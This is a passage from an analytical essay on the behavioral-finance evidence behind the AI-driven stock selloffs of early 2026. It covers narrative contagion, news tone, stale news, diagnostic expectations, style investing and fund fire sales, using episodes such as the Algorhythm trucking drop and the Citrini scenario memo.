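| 1.0 | 4 | 0.9 days | 98% |

Small differences in β near the threshold determine whether a story dies out or reaches a third of the population, but nobody can tell a story's β in advance. A Cato Institute review of Shiller's later book on the subject says we don't know why one narrative goes viral and another does not.

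A more basic objection is that a good fit is weak evidence that people caught the story from each other. In the model, mentions of a story rise slowly, then fast, then fall away. Sales of a new gadget can follow the same path, and so can press coverage of an event that journalists would have reported without copying one another. Because β, γ and the starting date are all free to vary, the model will fit a great many curves of this shape.

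Better evidence would come from measuring the rates directly, which researchers have rarely done. *An Epidemiological Model of Stock Investors* reproduces four pairs of estimates by Shiller and John Pound for the spread of interest in shares among investors. The contagion rates run from 3.7 to 20.7 a year and the stopping rates from 1.4 to 3.7. Those figures imply reproduction numbers between about 2 and 11 and an initial doubling time of two weeks to four months, which is too wide a range for forecasting. Carroll and Wang (2022), in *Epidemiological Expectations*, survey the economic research that builds on such models and note that other disciplines use them much more widely.

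Even the fastest spread that Shiller and Pound estimated is far too slow to explain February 2026, when whole industries lost a tenth of their value in a morning. News on a trading terminal reaches thousands of professionals in the same minute, without passing from person to person. Such a broadcast should have its largest effect at once, whereas contagion builds up. The epidemic model is therefore more plausible as an explanation of how fear of AI moved from software to insurance brokers and wealth managers over several weeks than of any single day's fall. But new AI products also appeared throughout those weeks, and they could have produced the same sequence.

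The simple model also assumes that a story stays the same as it spreads. David Hirshleifer argued in *Social Transmission Bias in Economics and Finance* (2020) that ideas shift in a consistent direction as people pass them on. For example, investors talk about their big wins more than their losses, and listeners don't account enough for the losses they don't hear about.

The same filter would favour extreme stories about AI. Suppose 10 of a software company's 1,000 customers replace its product with an AI agent and the rest renew their contracts. People retell half of the replacements but only one in 500 of the renewals, because renewals are less interesting. A listener would hear about five replacements and two renewals. All seven reports would be accurate, but about 70% of them would describe replacements, even though only 1% of customers had replaced the product.

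### Gloomy columns and the next day's prices

Researchers can count words in newspapers as a substitute for listening to investors' conversations. Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, used "Abreast of the Market", a daily Wall Street Journal column that explained the previous day's share movements. A computer program sorted the words of each column from 1984 to 1999 into 77 categories, and Tetlock combined these into the single score that captured the most day-to-day variation. The score turned out to measure pessimism, since it rose with words of negative outlook, weakness, failure and falling.

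The column suited the purpose because it contained little news. Its writers usually started work around 2:30 or 3 p.m., before the market closed, and traders on the exchange floor probably knew everything in it by the end of the day. If prices already reflected its contents, a gloomy column should have had no effect on the next day's trading. If it contained fresh bad news about companies, prices should have fallen and stayed down. If it reflected or fed a passing mood, prices should have fallen and then recovered.

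Tetlock found that a typical increase in pessimism preceded a drop of 8.1 basis points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average the next day, according to Investment Executive, and that the market later made up the loss. Trading was heavier after unusually gloomy or cheerful columns. Tetlock concedes that the result could reflect either mistaken beliefs or a brief drop in investors' willingness to bear risk. Low returns also made the next column gloomier.

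*Sentiment during recessions* (García, 2012) extended the test to New York Times financial columns from 1905 to 2005. A typical change in tone moved the Dow by 12 basis points the next day during recessions but only 3.5 in expansions, and more than half of the effect disappeared within four trading days. The tone of a morning's columns still predicted returns after 11 a.m., by which time traders should have acted on any real information in them.

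García admits that these tests are indirect. A more direct test needs something that changes the tone of the news without changing the facts it reports. The Journal's rotating schedule of columnists is one candidate, because some writers are gloomier than others regardless of what the market has done.

These effects are much smaller than the price moves in an AI selloff. The software index lost 4% on 3 February 2026, more than 30 times García's figure for recessions. But García and Tetlock measured ordinary variation in a routine column, which differs from a front page that names a new threat. Their work supports the claim that words with little news in them can move prices, but it is a weaker guide to how far.

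### Old news about one company

In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, Tetlock (2011) measured how stale a story was by comparing its text with the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices reacted less to stale stories than to new ones, but their reaction to stale stories tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that it was a mistake. Individual investors traded more aggressively when the news was stale, and the reversals were larger in shares they traded heavily.

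Finance professionals recognize old news more easily in a direct reprint than in an article that combines old facts from several sources. Fedyk and Hodson (2023), in *When can the market identify old news?*, showed this in an experiment, then studied 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal. Articles that recombined old information moved prices more than direct reprints did and were followed by larger reversals. In an earlier draft, Fedyk and Hodson (2019) reported that reactions to old news overall had declined over time, while the extra reaction to recombinations had grown.

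They link the result to *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. The software company from the discussion of salience was worth $92, given a 10% chance that AI would replace its product and cut its value from $100 to $20. Suppose a report appears that is twice as likely if replacement is coming than if it isn't. The odds of replacement should rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18%, and the company's value should fall to about $85. An investor who reads the report in three articles and counts each as separate evidence doubles the odds three times. That investor puts the chance of replacement at 47% and will pay only $62.

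The classic case of old news moving a price is the rise in the shares of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. It had rights to two experimental drugs, angiostatin and endostatin, which cut off a tumour's blood supply. On Sunday 3 May 1998 the New York Times ran a front-page story about the drugs. More than five months earlier, the findings had appeared in *Nature* and in several newspapers, including the Times itself.

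EntreMed's shares closed at about $12 on the Friday, opened at $85 on the Monday and ended that day at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* reported that the company had sales of $4.8 million the year before and had never made a profit. The enthusiasm spread to other biotechnology shares. EntreMed still closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks.

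The article did add a little. It quoted the director of the National Cancer Institute as having no higher priority than getting the drugs into human trials, and James Watson, who shared the Nobel prize for the structure of DNA, as predicting that their discoverer would cure cancer within two years. It also made clear that results in mice often fail in people. None of this was a new experimental result, and the article's placement seems to have mattered more than its contents. The Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* reports that investors on internet message boards predicted on the Sunday that a front-page story would send the price up sharply. Some buyers may therefore have had no view about tumours and just expected other people to buy.

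Unlike the stale stories in Tetlock's sample, this one affected the price for weeks. Investors may have overpaid in May, or they may have overlooked the *Nature* paper in November and corrected that mistake after the front-page story. The facts about the drugs were nearly the same when the stock traded at $12 and at $30, so it is hard to argue that both prices were right.

### A karaoke company and the truckers

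On Monday 9 February 2026, Algorhythm Holdings issued a press release, *SemiCab Demonstrates More Than 70% Reduction in Empty Trucking Miles*, announcing a white paper on its route-planning software. The results came from customers in India. Shares of American freight companies did not collapse. Shortly before the market opened on Thursday the 12th, Algorhythm promoted the white paper again in a new release, which said that customers were increasing the freight they handled by 300 to 400% without hiring more operations staff.

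C.H. Robinson, a large broker that matches shippers with truckers, fell as much as 24% that day and closed 15% lower. Landstar fell 16% in its worst day ever. The 17 companies that fell in the Dow Jones Transportation Average lost a combined $17.4 billion, according to *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks* (Dezember and Berger, 2026). Algorhythm had until recently sold karaoke machines. Estimates of its market value ranged from under $3 million to $6 million, and it had no software clients in the United States. SemiCab was handling thousands of loads a month in India, while C.H. Robinson manages more than 100,000 shipments a day.

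This story caused only part of the $17.4 billion loss. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% that day, while the transport average lost 4%. If transport shares normally move in line with the market, the market's fall could account for about two fifths of the loss, though fear of AI also caused some of that fall.

The claim about staffing was new on Thursday. The claim about empty miles was three days old, and Assis (2026), in *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty*, remarked that citing it was odd. But the analyst Jonathan Chappell of Evercore ISI called it "the best and only reason" he had heard for the fall. So many people tried to download the white paper that the website crashed, and few of them can have read it before selling. Prices recovered a little as traders worked out where the panic had come from. For much of the morning,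 traders were probably reacting to the falling prices themselves and only learned the explanation later.

Investors did draw some distinctions. J.B. Hunt, which runs its own trucks, fell 5%, a third as much as the brokers. That makes sense, because a program that matches loads to trucks threatens brokers more than truck owners. Other falls are harder to justify. Expeditors, which arranges air and sea freight, lost 13%. The drug distributors McKesson and Cardinal Health also lost about 4% each, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'*, a Bloomberg report.

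An investor could reasonably have sold without believing the release. Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the industry but thought it fairly likely that someone eventually would. Investors had been treating transport as a refuge from AI, and C.H. Robinson's shares had closed at a record $200.59 the Friday before. If investors had ignored the threat from AI when setting that price, it was too high, and any reminder of the threat could have lowered it. But this doesn't explain why the shares fell 15% that Thursday, since the possibility of automated freight brokerage was already public. C.H. Robinson had been cutting manual work with AI and had reported profits above Wall Street's estimates in January, according to Parmar and Sarkar (2026), reporting for Reuters.

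Their prices imply that the shares had climbed back to about $190 by 20 February. On the following Monday they were down another 6%.

### A memo from 2028

That Monday, 23 February, was the first trading day after Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini, a small investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises for Fortune, AI agents have by then taken over so much office work that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Laid-off professionals spend less, which hurts companies that had nothing to do with AI. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction".

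The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on the Monday. American Express lost 7.2%, Mastercard 5.8% and Visa 4.5%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Investors also had other reasons to sell. On the Saturday, President Trump had raised a new temporary tariff on other countries from 10% to 15%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Tension with Iran was growing. IBM's shares fell 13.1% after Anthropic introduced new coding tools, which was news about a real product.

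Individual companies' share prices help more than the index in separating the memo's effect from the tariff's. Card networks fell four to six times as much as the market, and Citrini's scenario gives investors a reason for that, while tariffs give no obvious one. Sosnick (2026), writing for Interactive Brokers that day, lists Visa, Mastercard and the delivery company DoorDash among the kinds of business the scenario put at risk. He was surprised that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen before falling. The memo and the tariff were both public by then, so a market that absorbs news instantly should have fallen at the open. Investors may still have been passing the memo around on Monday morning, although news that arrived during the day, such as IBM's, could also explain the delay.

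Krugman (2026), in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which thousands of listeners took for a news report. The comparison is a little unfair to the sellers of 2026, who knew that the events were invented but may have changed their minds about how likely such events were.

Citrini's memo reasoned from AI agents to lost salaries to unpaid card bills, without new data about any company. Such reasoning can be worth money even when each step is already public, and a reader who had never connected office layoffs with American Express learned something. But a memo that joins familiar worries into one account is also close to the kind of article that Fedyk and Hodson found moves prices too far. Their result is an average over many articles, most of them less interesting than this one, so it doesn't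 show whether this argument was good. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

### Separating news from repetition, and words from trades

*Say, Echo, Do* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes a way to separate articles that contain news from those that merely repeat it. "Say" is what institutions state, "Echo" is what the media repeat, and "Do" is what institutions buy and sell.

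For each article, the method weighs the possibility that it arose independently against the possibility that it descends from an earlier one:

**chance that an article is news = μf₀ / (μf₀ + the sum of g × f over all earlier articles)**

Here μf₀ is the rate at which fresh articles with such content appear regardless of earlier coverage. For each earlier article, g is larger if it appeared more recently, and f is larger if its meaning is closer to the new article's. If μf₀ is 1 and the earlier articles contribute 3, there is a 25% chance that the new article is news. Thursday's mentions of Algorhythm's empty-miles claim would score low, because the company had made the same claim in nearly the same words on Monday.

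Repetition multiplies a story's effect on the price. If each article moves the price by φ₀ and prompts n further articles on average, the total effect is φ₀ / (1 − n). This is twice the effect of a single article when n is 0.5, and five times when n is 0.8. The number n is like the reproduction number of an epidemic, but it must stay below 1 for the total to be finite.

Alzahrani tested the method on 29 simulated markets, where he knew which articles were copies. In the main one, it estimated that 42.2% of articles were echoes, and the true figure was 42.7%. In all 29 markets, more negative echoes were followed by higher returns. Independent news also had the expected relationship with returns in every market, but the relationship was clear in only 21.

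The part about trades deals with institutions that talk a share down while buying it. In the model this pays when

**φ² < 2λk < φ**

where φ is how strongly the price responds to the institution's words, λ is how far its own trades move the price, and k is the cost of misreporting. If φ is 0.5, for example, 2λk has to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. With a higher cost the institution merely understates what it knows. Alzahrani looked for such cases by checking whether an institution's past statements and trades had pointed in opposite directions. Given one false alarm and one other event, this check ranked the false alarm as more suspicious about 90% of the time. But once he accounted for the echoes, the institution's own words no longer predicted returns.

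He has not yet tested any of this on real markets, and the simulation uses the theory's assumptions, including that an echo adds no information. In practice, an editor who repeats a story may know something about its importance, and fifty editors together may know more. Real investors also learn about large funds' trades late. On 12 February, anyone could see C.H. Robinson's price falling and read the reasons people gave, but the large funds trading the shares had not yet disclosed their trades.

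## How a story becomes a growth forecast that moves too far

C.H. Robinson's shares fell 15% on 12 February 2026. At a discount rate of 9%, the price formula gives the same fall if investors lower their forecast of the company's long-run growth from 5% to 4.3%. Probably few of the sellers that morning had such a number in mind. The story about automated freight gave them a reason to expect less growth, but no estimate of how much less. According to the theory of *diagnostic expectations*, people in this position revise their forecasts in the right direction but by too much.

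### Exaggerating what has become more likely

A doctor reading a positive test result is the example that Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) use in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*. The patient really is more likely to be ill than before the test. But illness is also the possibility whose chance has risen most, so it comes readily to mind, and the doctor forgets how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this habit the representativeness heuristic. In the theory, people judge the probability of each outcome as

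**p × (p / p₀)^θ, rescaled so that all the outcomes add up to 1**

where p is the correct probability after the news, p₀ is the correct probability before it, and θ measures the exaggeration. When θ is 0, people judge correctly.

In the earlier example of a software company, a report should have raised investors' estimate of the chance that AI would replace its product from 10% to 18%. With θ at 1, they raise it to 31%, as if they had counted the report twice. They would then pay about $75 for a share that is worth $85 at the correct estimate.

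For a forecast such as a growth rate, the theory takes a simpler form:

**Eᶿ = Eₜ + θ(Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁)**

Eₜ is the best forecast given today's information, Eₜ₋₁ is the best forecast before the news, and Eᶿ is the forecast people actually make. Suppose news justifies cutting the forecast of a company's long-run growth from 5% to 4.5%. With θ at 1, investors cut it by another half a percentage point, to 4%. At a discount rate of 9%, the price falls by 20% instead of the justified 11%.

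| θ | Growth investors expect | Price | Change on the news | Later change, as the error fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (underreaction) | 4.75% | 23.5 × D | −6% | −6% |
| 0 | 4.5% | 22.2 × D | −11% | none |
| 0.5 | 4.25% | 21.1 × D | −16% | +6% |
| 1 | 4% | 20 × D | −20% | +11% |

The later rise can happen without good news, because once the news is old, Eₜ and Eₜ₋₁ are equal, the second term is zero, and investors' forecast returns to 4.5%.

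Good news produces larger errors, because the price becomes more sensitive as growth approaches the discount rate. If news justifies raising the growth forecast to 5.5%, the price should rise 14%. If investors raise their forecast to 6% instead, the price rises 33%, then falls 14% when they correct it. The chip index had more than doubled in the first half of 2026, so part of its fall in the autumn could have been the correction of an earlier overreaction to good news about AI spending.

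### Analysts' forecasts and what followed them

Nobody can observe θ directly, but analysts publish forecasts of each company's yearly earnings growth over the next three to five years. The economist Rafael La Porta noticed in 1996 that shares with the most optimistic forecasts later did badly. Bordalo and colleagues, who include La Porta, repeated his test with 20 more years of data. For each December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted American companies into ten groups by forecast growth.

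| | Lowest forecasts | Highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly earnings growth | 4% | 38% |
| Change in earnings over the previous three years | −8% | +56% |
| Average time on the stock market | 27.5 years | 6.8 years |
| Share of companies making a loss | 12% | 31% |
| Return over the next year | 15% | 3% |

Analysts had good reason to expect more from the top group. Among companies with positive earnings at the start and end of a five-year period, those in the top group grew earnings by 11% a year, compared with 8% for the rest. The group also contained more of the rare companies that grew by over 40% a year. But analysts had expected the group to average 39%. They had noticed a real difference and greatly exaggerated it, which is how the theory differs from simple extrapolation.

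Analysts lowered their long-term forecasts for the top group by an average of 2.6 percentage points over the following year, even for companies whose earnings had beaten expectations. An analyst who just projected recent surprises forward would have raised those companies' forecasts.

Bordalo and colleagues used the earnings and forecasts to estimate θ at 0.9, which means that forecasters reacted to news almost twice as strongly as they should have. Although the estimate did not use share returns, the resulting model produced a return gap of 8.6 percentage points between the extreme groups, compared with 12 in the data.

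By this rough calculation, the software index's 26% fall corresponds to a cut of 1.4 percentage points in expected long-run growth. With θ at 0.9, news would have justified a cut of about 0.74 points and a fall of 16%, and the index would have risen about 14% once the overreaction ended. It actually rose at least 35% from its April low to October. Either investors overreacted far more than analysts usually do, or most of the rebound came from better news or a lower discount rate.

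The speed is also a problem, because the estimate suggests that forecasters compare today's outlook with the one from about three years earlier, so their errors should take years to fade, not six months. When analysts had raised a growth forecast over three years, actual growth fell short of the forecast by about 0.3 points for each point they had added. Revisions over a single year predicted the shortfall less well, and the data don't cover revisions made in an afternoon.

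The evidence for overreaction is weakest for bad news, which matters most in a selloff. If people overreact to bad news, analysts should have been too pessimistic about the bottom group of companies, but they were slightly too optimistic even about those. Bordalo and colleagues think this may be because earnings at such companies typically stayed flat rather than collapsed, so analysts did not have a disaster in mind. If that is right, analysts could still be too pessimistic about a software company facing replacement by AI, but their data do not show this.

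The top group's low returns could also have another cause, because the gap is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the companies' profitability. However, controlling for a characteristic like profitability does not show that investors earned a reward for risk.

### Optimism about the whole market

*Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) combined long-term growth forecasts for S&P 500 companies into one index. Between 1981 and 2015, the index accounted for 25% of the variation in the market's returns over the following five years, with higher expected growth followed by lower returns. Forecasts of growth over the next year accounted for only 3%, which fits the way shares are valued, since most of a share's value comes from earnings beyond that year.

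Upward revisions to forecasts preceded disappointing earnings growth and low returns. A typical upward revision over one year left an investor about 12% poorer after five years than they would otherwise have been. Poor returns followed the very high forecasts of the internet boom in 1999 and 2000, and returns were high after forecasts fell sharply in the 2008 crisis. Although 2008 is only one case, it is a better precedent for a selloff than anything in the comparison of individual companies.

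One objection is that analysts might choose growth forecasts to justify current prices. If so, the forecasts would add no information beyond the price. Bordalo and colleagues found that the forecasts still predicted returns after controlling for the ratio of prices to dividends, but they added little to the prediction. The ratio alone accounted for 48% of the variation in five-year returns, and adding the forecasts raised that to 52%. The sample also covers only about seven separate five-year periods.

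The pattern also appears in data on individual companies, even without the years around the internet boom and the financial crisis. But in that data, revisions and earlier forecasts explained only about 1% of the variation in returns, so knowing that analysts have become gloomier about Salesforce would help very little in predicting its returns.

The forecast index and its revisions explained 31% of the variation in later market returns, compared with 13% for past earnings growth. Investors were therefore probably also overreacting to news that had not yet reached company accounts, such as the arrival of a new technology, an example Bordalo and colleagues give. The error also seems to be concentrated in fashionable industries. Shares with low growth forecasts normally beat those with high ones by 5.5% a year, but the gap widened to 23.5% when expected growth for the whole market was 15.5%,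 above its average of 12.2%.

### What investors say they expect

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys of expected stock market returns taken between 1963 and 2011, covering small investors, finance chiefs, investment newsletters and consumers. The answers mostly rose and fell together. Investors expected higher returns after the market had risen and when prices were high relative to dividends. Converted into percentages, the answers to a Gallup survey implied an expected return over the next year of 14.3% in January 2000, near the top of the internet boom, and 3.9% in February 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis.

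They had it the wrong way round. High expectations tended to precede low returns.

These surveys help with the joint-hypothesis problem, the difficulty of telling a mistaken forecast from a change in the return investors demand. If prices fall because investors demand a higher return, they should expect to earn more after the fall, but they say they expect less. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) point to the same conflict between the surveys and the leading models with rational investors.

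Survey answers depend on wording, and some economists give them little weight. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that people act on what they say, since money flowed into share funds when reported expectations were high. But the surveys differ a good deal. The previous year's market return alone explained 61% of the variation in Gallup's answers and almost none in Shiller's. The people who answer surveys also don't necessarily set Nvidia's share price. Every investor who sold shares in February 2009 sold to a buyer who was presumably more optimistic.

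The surveys are also hard to reconcile with the theory of diagnostic expectations. In the theory's basic form, investors misjudge a company's earnings but think its shares are fairly priced, so they expect a normal return after a selloff. If they expect a low return, they are making a second mistake by projecting the fall in price itself into the future.

### Strong evidence and reliable evidence

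Investors who overreact to one kind of news may well underreact to another. In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation, which is that people pay too much attention to the *strength* of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its *weight* (how statistically reliable it is). *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) showed in two laboratory experiments that this distinction affects trading and prices as well as confidence.

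Suppose an investor thinks that either 60% or 40% of a software company's customers plan to cut seats, and that the two are equally likely. The investor asks three randomly chosen customers, and all three plan cuts. In a separate inquiry, 19 out of 33 do. The second result is stronger evidence for the worse case, even though 19 out of 33 is barely more than half and three out of three sounds overwhelming. It should raise the probability of the worse case from 50% to 88%, while the first result should raise it to 77%. Each customer who plans cuts multiplies the odds of the worse case by 1.5, and each who doesn't divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters, which is three in the first inquiry and five in the second.

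Cursor's decision to drop Sanity's product was strong evidence with little weight, because it was striking but concerned only one customer. A renewal rate that stays at 98% for years is unremarkable but reflects thousands of decisions, so it has less strength and more weight. On this account, investors would overreact to Cursor's decision and underreact to the renewals. However, the renewal rate has that weight only as evidence that customers stay, since they may renew with fewer seats.

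Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998), in *A Model of Investor Sentiment*, showed how one investor could underreact to single earnings reports and overreact to a series of them. In their model, a company's earnings follow a random walk, so after a bad surprise the next one is equally likely to be good or bad. The investor mistakenly believes that earnings are always in one of two states, one in which surprises tend to reverse and one in which they tend to continue. He uses each report to judge which state earnings are in.

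Suppose, for example, that the investor thinks a bad surprise has a one-third chance of being followed by another in the reversing state and a three-quarters chance in the continuing state. After the first bad surprise, he gives the continuing state a 20% chance and ignores the possibility that the state changes later.

| Bad surprises in a row | Chance he gives the continuing state | Chance he gives another bad surprise | True chance |
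|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 64% | 50% |

After one bad surprise, an investor expects some of it to reverse, so he sells too little. By the third bad surprise, he mistakenly sees a trend.

AI news in early 2026 came in a run of this kind, from Cowork and its plugins in January to the security tool and Citrini's memo in February. Investors who thought like the one in the model would have underreacted to the first news and overreacted to the last. Software stocks had their steepest one-day fall after the plugins, which is rather early in the run for an error that grows with repetition. Steady renewals do not create a run of good news to offset this, because a figure that matches expectations is not a surprise.

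In the 1998 model, investors see a trend that doesn't exist. With diagnostic expectations, they exaggerate something true, so their errors should be larger when news does help predict the future. Bordalo and colleagues found some support for this in 2019. The gap in returns between stocks with low and high growth forecasts was about 7 percentage points where earnings growth persisted least and nearly 12 where it persisted most. If diagnostic expectations are the right explanation, a real threat from AI would make an overreaction more likely, so finding that the threat was real would not show that the price was right.

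### Forecasts that move too little

Other researchers have found that forecasters are slow to change their minds. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, Philipp Krueger, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar studied analysts' forecasts of earnings per share one and two years ahead. Bordalo and colleagues report that these forecasts underreacted to news about profits. When analysts raised a forecast, actual earnings tended to be higher than even the new forecast. Bouchaud and his co-authors call such expectations "sticky".

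Bordalo and colleagues found some of the same underreaction in their data at those horizons, but overreaction in the long-term forecasts. They suggest that analysts are slow to change their near-term numbers and react too strongly when forecasting the distant future. The gradual rise during 2026 in forecasts of that year's software earnings looks like underreaction.

If that is right, steady forecasts during a selloff are poor evidence that investors have panicked. In February 2026, analysts still expected good earnings from software companies, but they could have been either right or slow to lower their forecasts. Share prices depend mostly on earnings in later years, and the evidence suggests that forecasts for those years move too far. Even so, analysts' near-term forecasts are not a neutral standard for judging share prices.

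Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, tested analysts' use of narratives more directly. He collected 35,203 calls in which American managers presented their annual results, along with the forecasts analysts issued in the 15 days after each call. He hid every figure and date in the managers' prepared remarks, so that only the wording counted, and used a language model to convert the remarks into numerical form. Adding the wording to hundreds of accounting and market measures reduced errors in predicting later earnings by 7 to 9%, and also helped predict analysts' forecasts. Analysts were therefore paying attention to real information in the wording, and Matera concludes that on the whole they use it rationally.

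Matera then looked for errors in how analysts respond to particular themes. A second language model rewrote each presentation to stress one theme, such as optimism or uncertainty, while keeping the company's figures the same. He fed the rewrites into his statistical models and compared the change in predicted forecasts with the change in predicted earnings. More talk of uncertainty lowered predicted forecasts by 9 basis points of the share price and predicted earnings by 41. For a $100 share, analysts would cut their forecast by 9 cents when 41 cents was warranted. But they overreacted to optimism and to talk about the world economy.

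When managers stressed risks, analysts cut their forecasts by less than a quarter of the amount that later earnings justified, which suggests that professionals are not too easily frightened. Investors who sold software shares while analysts held their forecasts steady might have been correcting for this underreaction.

No analyst read the rewritten presentations, so the effects are a model's estimate of how analysts would have reacted. The forecasts also run only one to three years ahead, the range in which other studies find underreaction. And managers were talking about their own companies, usually favourably. An analyst who has learned to discount a chief executive's caution may respond differently to a rival's product launch or a memo from 2028.

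## How selling pushes prices too low, and why bargain hunters do not stop it

Every seller needs a buyer, so when many holders want to sell at once, the price falls until others agree to take the shares. How far it falls depends on how many possible buyers there are, how confident they are about the shares' value, and how long they can wait. If enough well-informed buyers had money ready, a wave of mistaken selling would barely move the price.

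### Who sold software shares in early 2026

Short sellers increased their bets against software companies before the steepest falls. They sell borrowed shares, so the proportion of an industry's shares that is on loan roughly measures those bets. For North American software and services, *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) puts this proportion at 0.6 to 0.65% of market value in the summer of 2025, 0.845% on 31 December and 1.2% on 20 January 2026. Short positions had roughly doubled by 20 January, ten days before Anthropic released the plugins that set off the steepest falls.

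Hedge funds were also selling shares they owned. Goldman Sachs can see many funds' positions because it lends to them and handles their trades. *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) cites Goldman data showing that by early February hedge funds had sold more software shares that year, net of purchases, than shares in any other part of the market. Their net exposure to software (holdings minus short positions) had fallen from 7% at the start of the year to a record low of 4.2%. Falling prices explain only part of that decline. Goldman's basket of software shares was down 19% by 4 February, which would have reduced an untouched 7% position only to about 5.7%, so the rest must have come from trading.

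The shorting went beyond software. Asianet Newsable's *AI Fear Trade* cites Goldman figures showing that, across American shares as a whole, short sales outpaced purchases by about two to one between 30 January and 5 February.

*Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by The Wealth Advisor, says some short sellers concentrated on companies selling basic automation that new AI tools could easily copy. But it also describes indiscriminate selling, which gave funds an opportunity to add to their bets. The data firm S3 Partners estimated that short sellers gained $24 billion while the industry lost $1 trillion in total. Short sellers therefore made about 2.4% of what shareholders lost, which suggests that their positions covered only a few per cent of the shares.

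Investors also appear to have sold the industry as a block. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026) cites JPMorgan on traders selling whole baskets of shares and funds cutting their positions under automatic rules. It also reports that the software fund IGV had its busiest day in 25 years. These details need better support because the source is a personal blog, but block selling would produce heavy trading in a sector fund.

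### Why strong and weak companies fall together

Investors often decide how much to put into a category, such as software or small companies, before they think about any single share. Barberis and Shleifer (2003), in *Style investing*, built a model of a market with two such categories, X and Y. Some investors, whom they call switchers, move money into whichever category has recently done better and take it out of the other. Informed traders bet against them, but only up to a point. The price of each share in category X is then

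**P = D + (1/c) × the sum of mᵏ⁻¹ × (Xₖ − Yₖ)/2 over all past periods k**

D is what the share is worth. Xₖ and Yₖ are the average price changes in the two categories k periods ago. The number m, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly switchers forget past returns, and c is larger when informed traders resist more strongly. Barberis and Shleifer set m to 0.95 and c to 1.25 in their simulations.

Suppose software and chip shares all trade at $50, and bad news lowers the value of every software company by $2 a share. Software shares drop to $48, as they should. In the next period, switchers notice that software has done worse than chips, and their selling takes another $0.80 off each software share. Their purchases add $0.80 to each chip share, although nothing has happened to chip makers. That widens the gap in performance, so one period later software shares are $1.40 too cheap. The error eventually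 fades if no more bad news arrives.

The second part of the formula is the same for every share in the category, so a software company whose own prospects have improved still sells for $1.40 less than it is worth. In the simulations, news about two companies in the same category had a correlation of 0.14, after removing the market's overall movement, but their returns had a correlation of 0.34.

Chessum reports that investors leaving software in early 2026 moved into chip and memory makers, among others. This fits the model but is only weak evidence for it, because better AI agents could reasonably make a chip company worth more and a software company worth less. So investors who valued every company separately might have made the same trades.

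A cleaner test uses shares that change category while the underlying business stays the same. In *Comovement*, Barberis, Shleifer and Wurgler studied companies joining and leaving the S&P 500. After a company joined, its shares moved more closely with the index and less closely with shares outside it, and the opposite happened after a company left. Evidence for the model's predictions about momentum and later reversals is more mixed. In *Style investing, comovement and return predictability*, Wahal and Yavuz (2013) found that a category's past returns helped explain later share returns only in some versions of their tests.

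Exchange-traded funds turn selling of a whole category into selling of individual shares. When investors sell units of a software fund, the price of a unit drops slightly below the value of the shares it represents. Trading firms buy these units, exchange them for the underlying shares and sell those. This puts selling pressure on every company in the fund according to its weight, regardless of how exposed it is to AI.

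Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2018), in *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?*, estimate that a typical increase in the proportion of a company's shares held by exchange-traded funds goes with 16% more daily volatility. A share that normally moves 2% a day would move about 2.3%. To test whether fund ownership causes the extra volatility, they used changes in index membership, which alter who owns a share without altering the company. Higher fund ownership also made price moves more likely to reverse, which suggests that part of the extra movement was noise. But the effect adds only modestly to ordinary daily swings, whereas the software index lost more than 26% over several months.

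### Funds that have to sell

Mutual funds must pay clients who want their money back, and most keep little cash, so large withdrawals force them to sell shares. If many owners of the same stock must sell, its usual buyers may be short of money too. The shares then go to outsiders who know less about the stock and will pay less for it, which economists call a *fire sale*.

Coval and Stafford (2005), in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, looked for fire sales among American mutual funds between 1980 and 2004. For each share and quarter they calculated

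**pressure = (owners buying after large inflows − owners selling after large outflows) / all owners**

where "large" means more than 5% of the fund's assets. If 47 funds own a share, 11 of them sell after large outflows and one buys after a large inflow, the pressure is −10/47, or about −21%. Coval and Stafford counted anything at or below −15% as a fire sale. The table gives returns compared with the market.

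| Who was selling | Return in the quarter of selling | What happened over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Many owners, after outflows above 5% | −10.1% | +6.15% |
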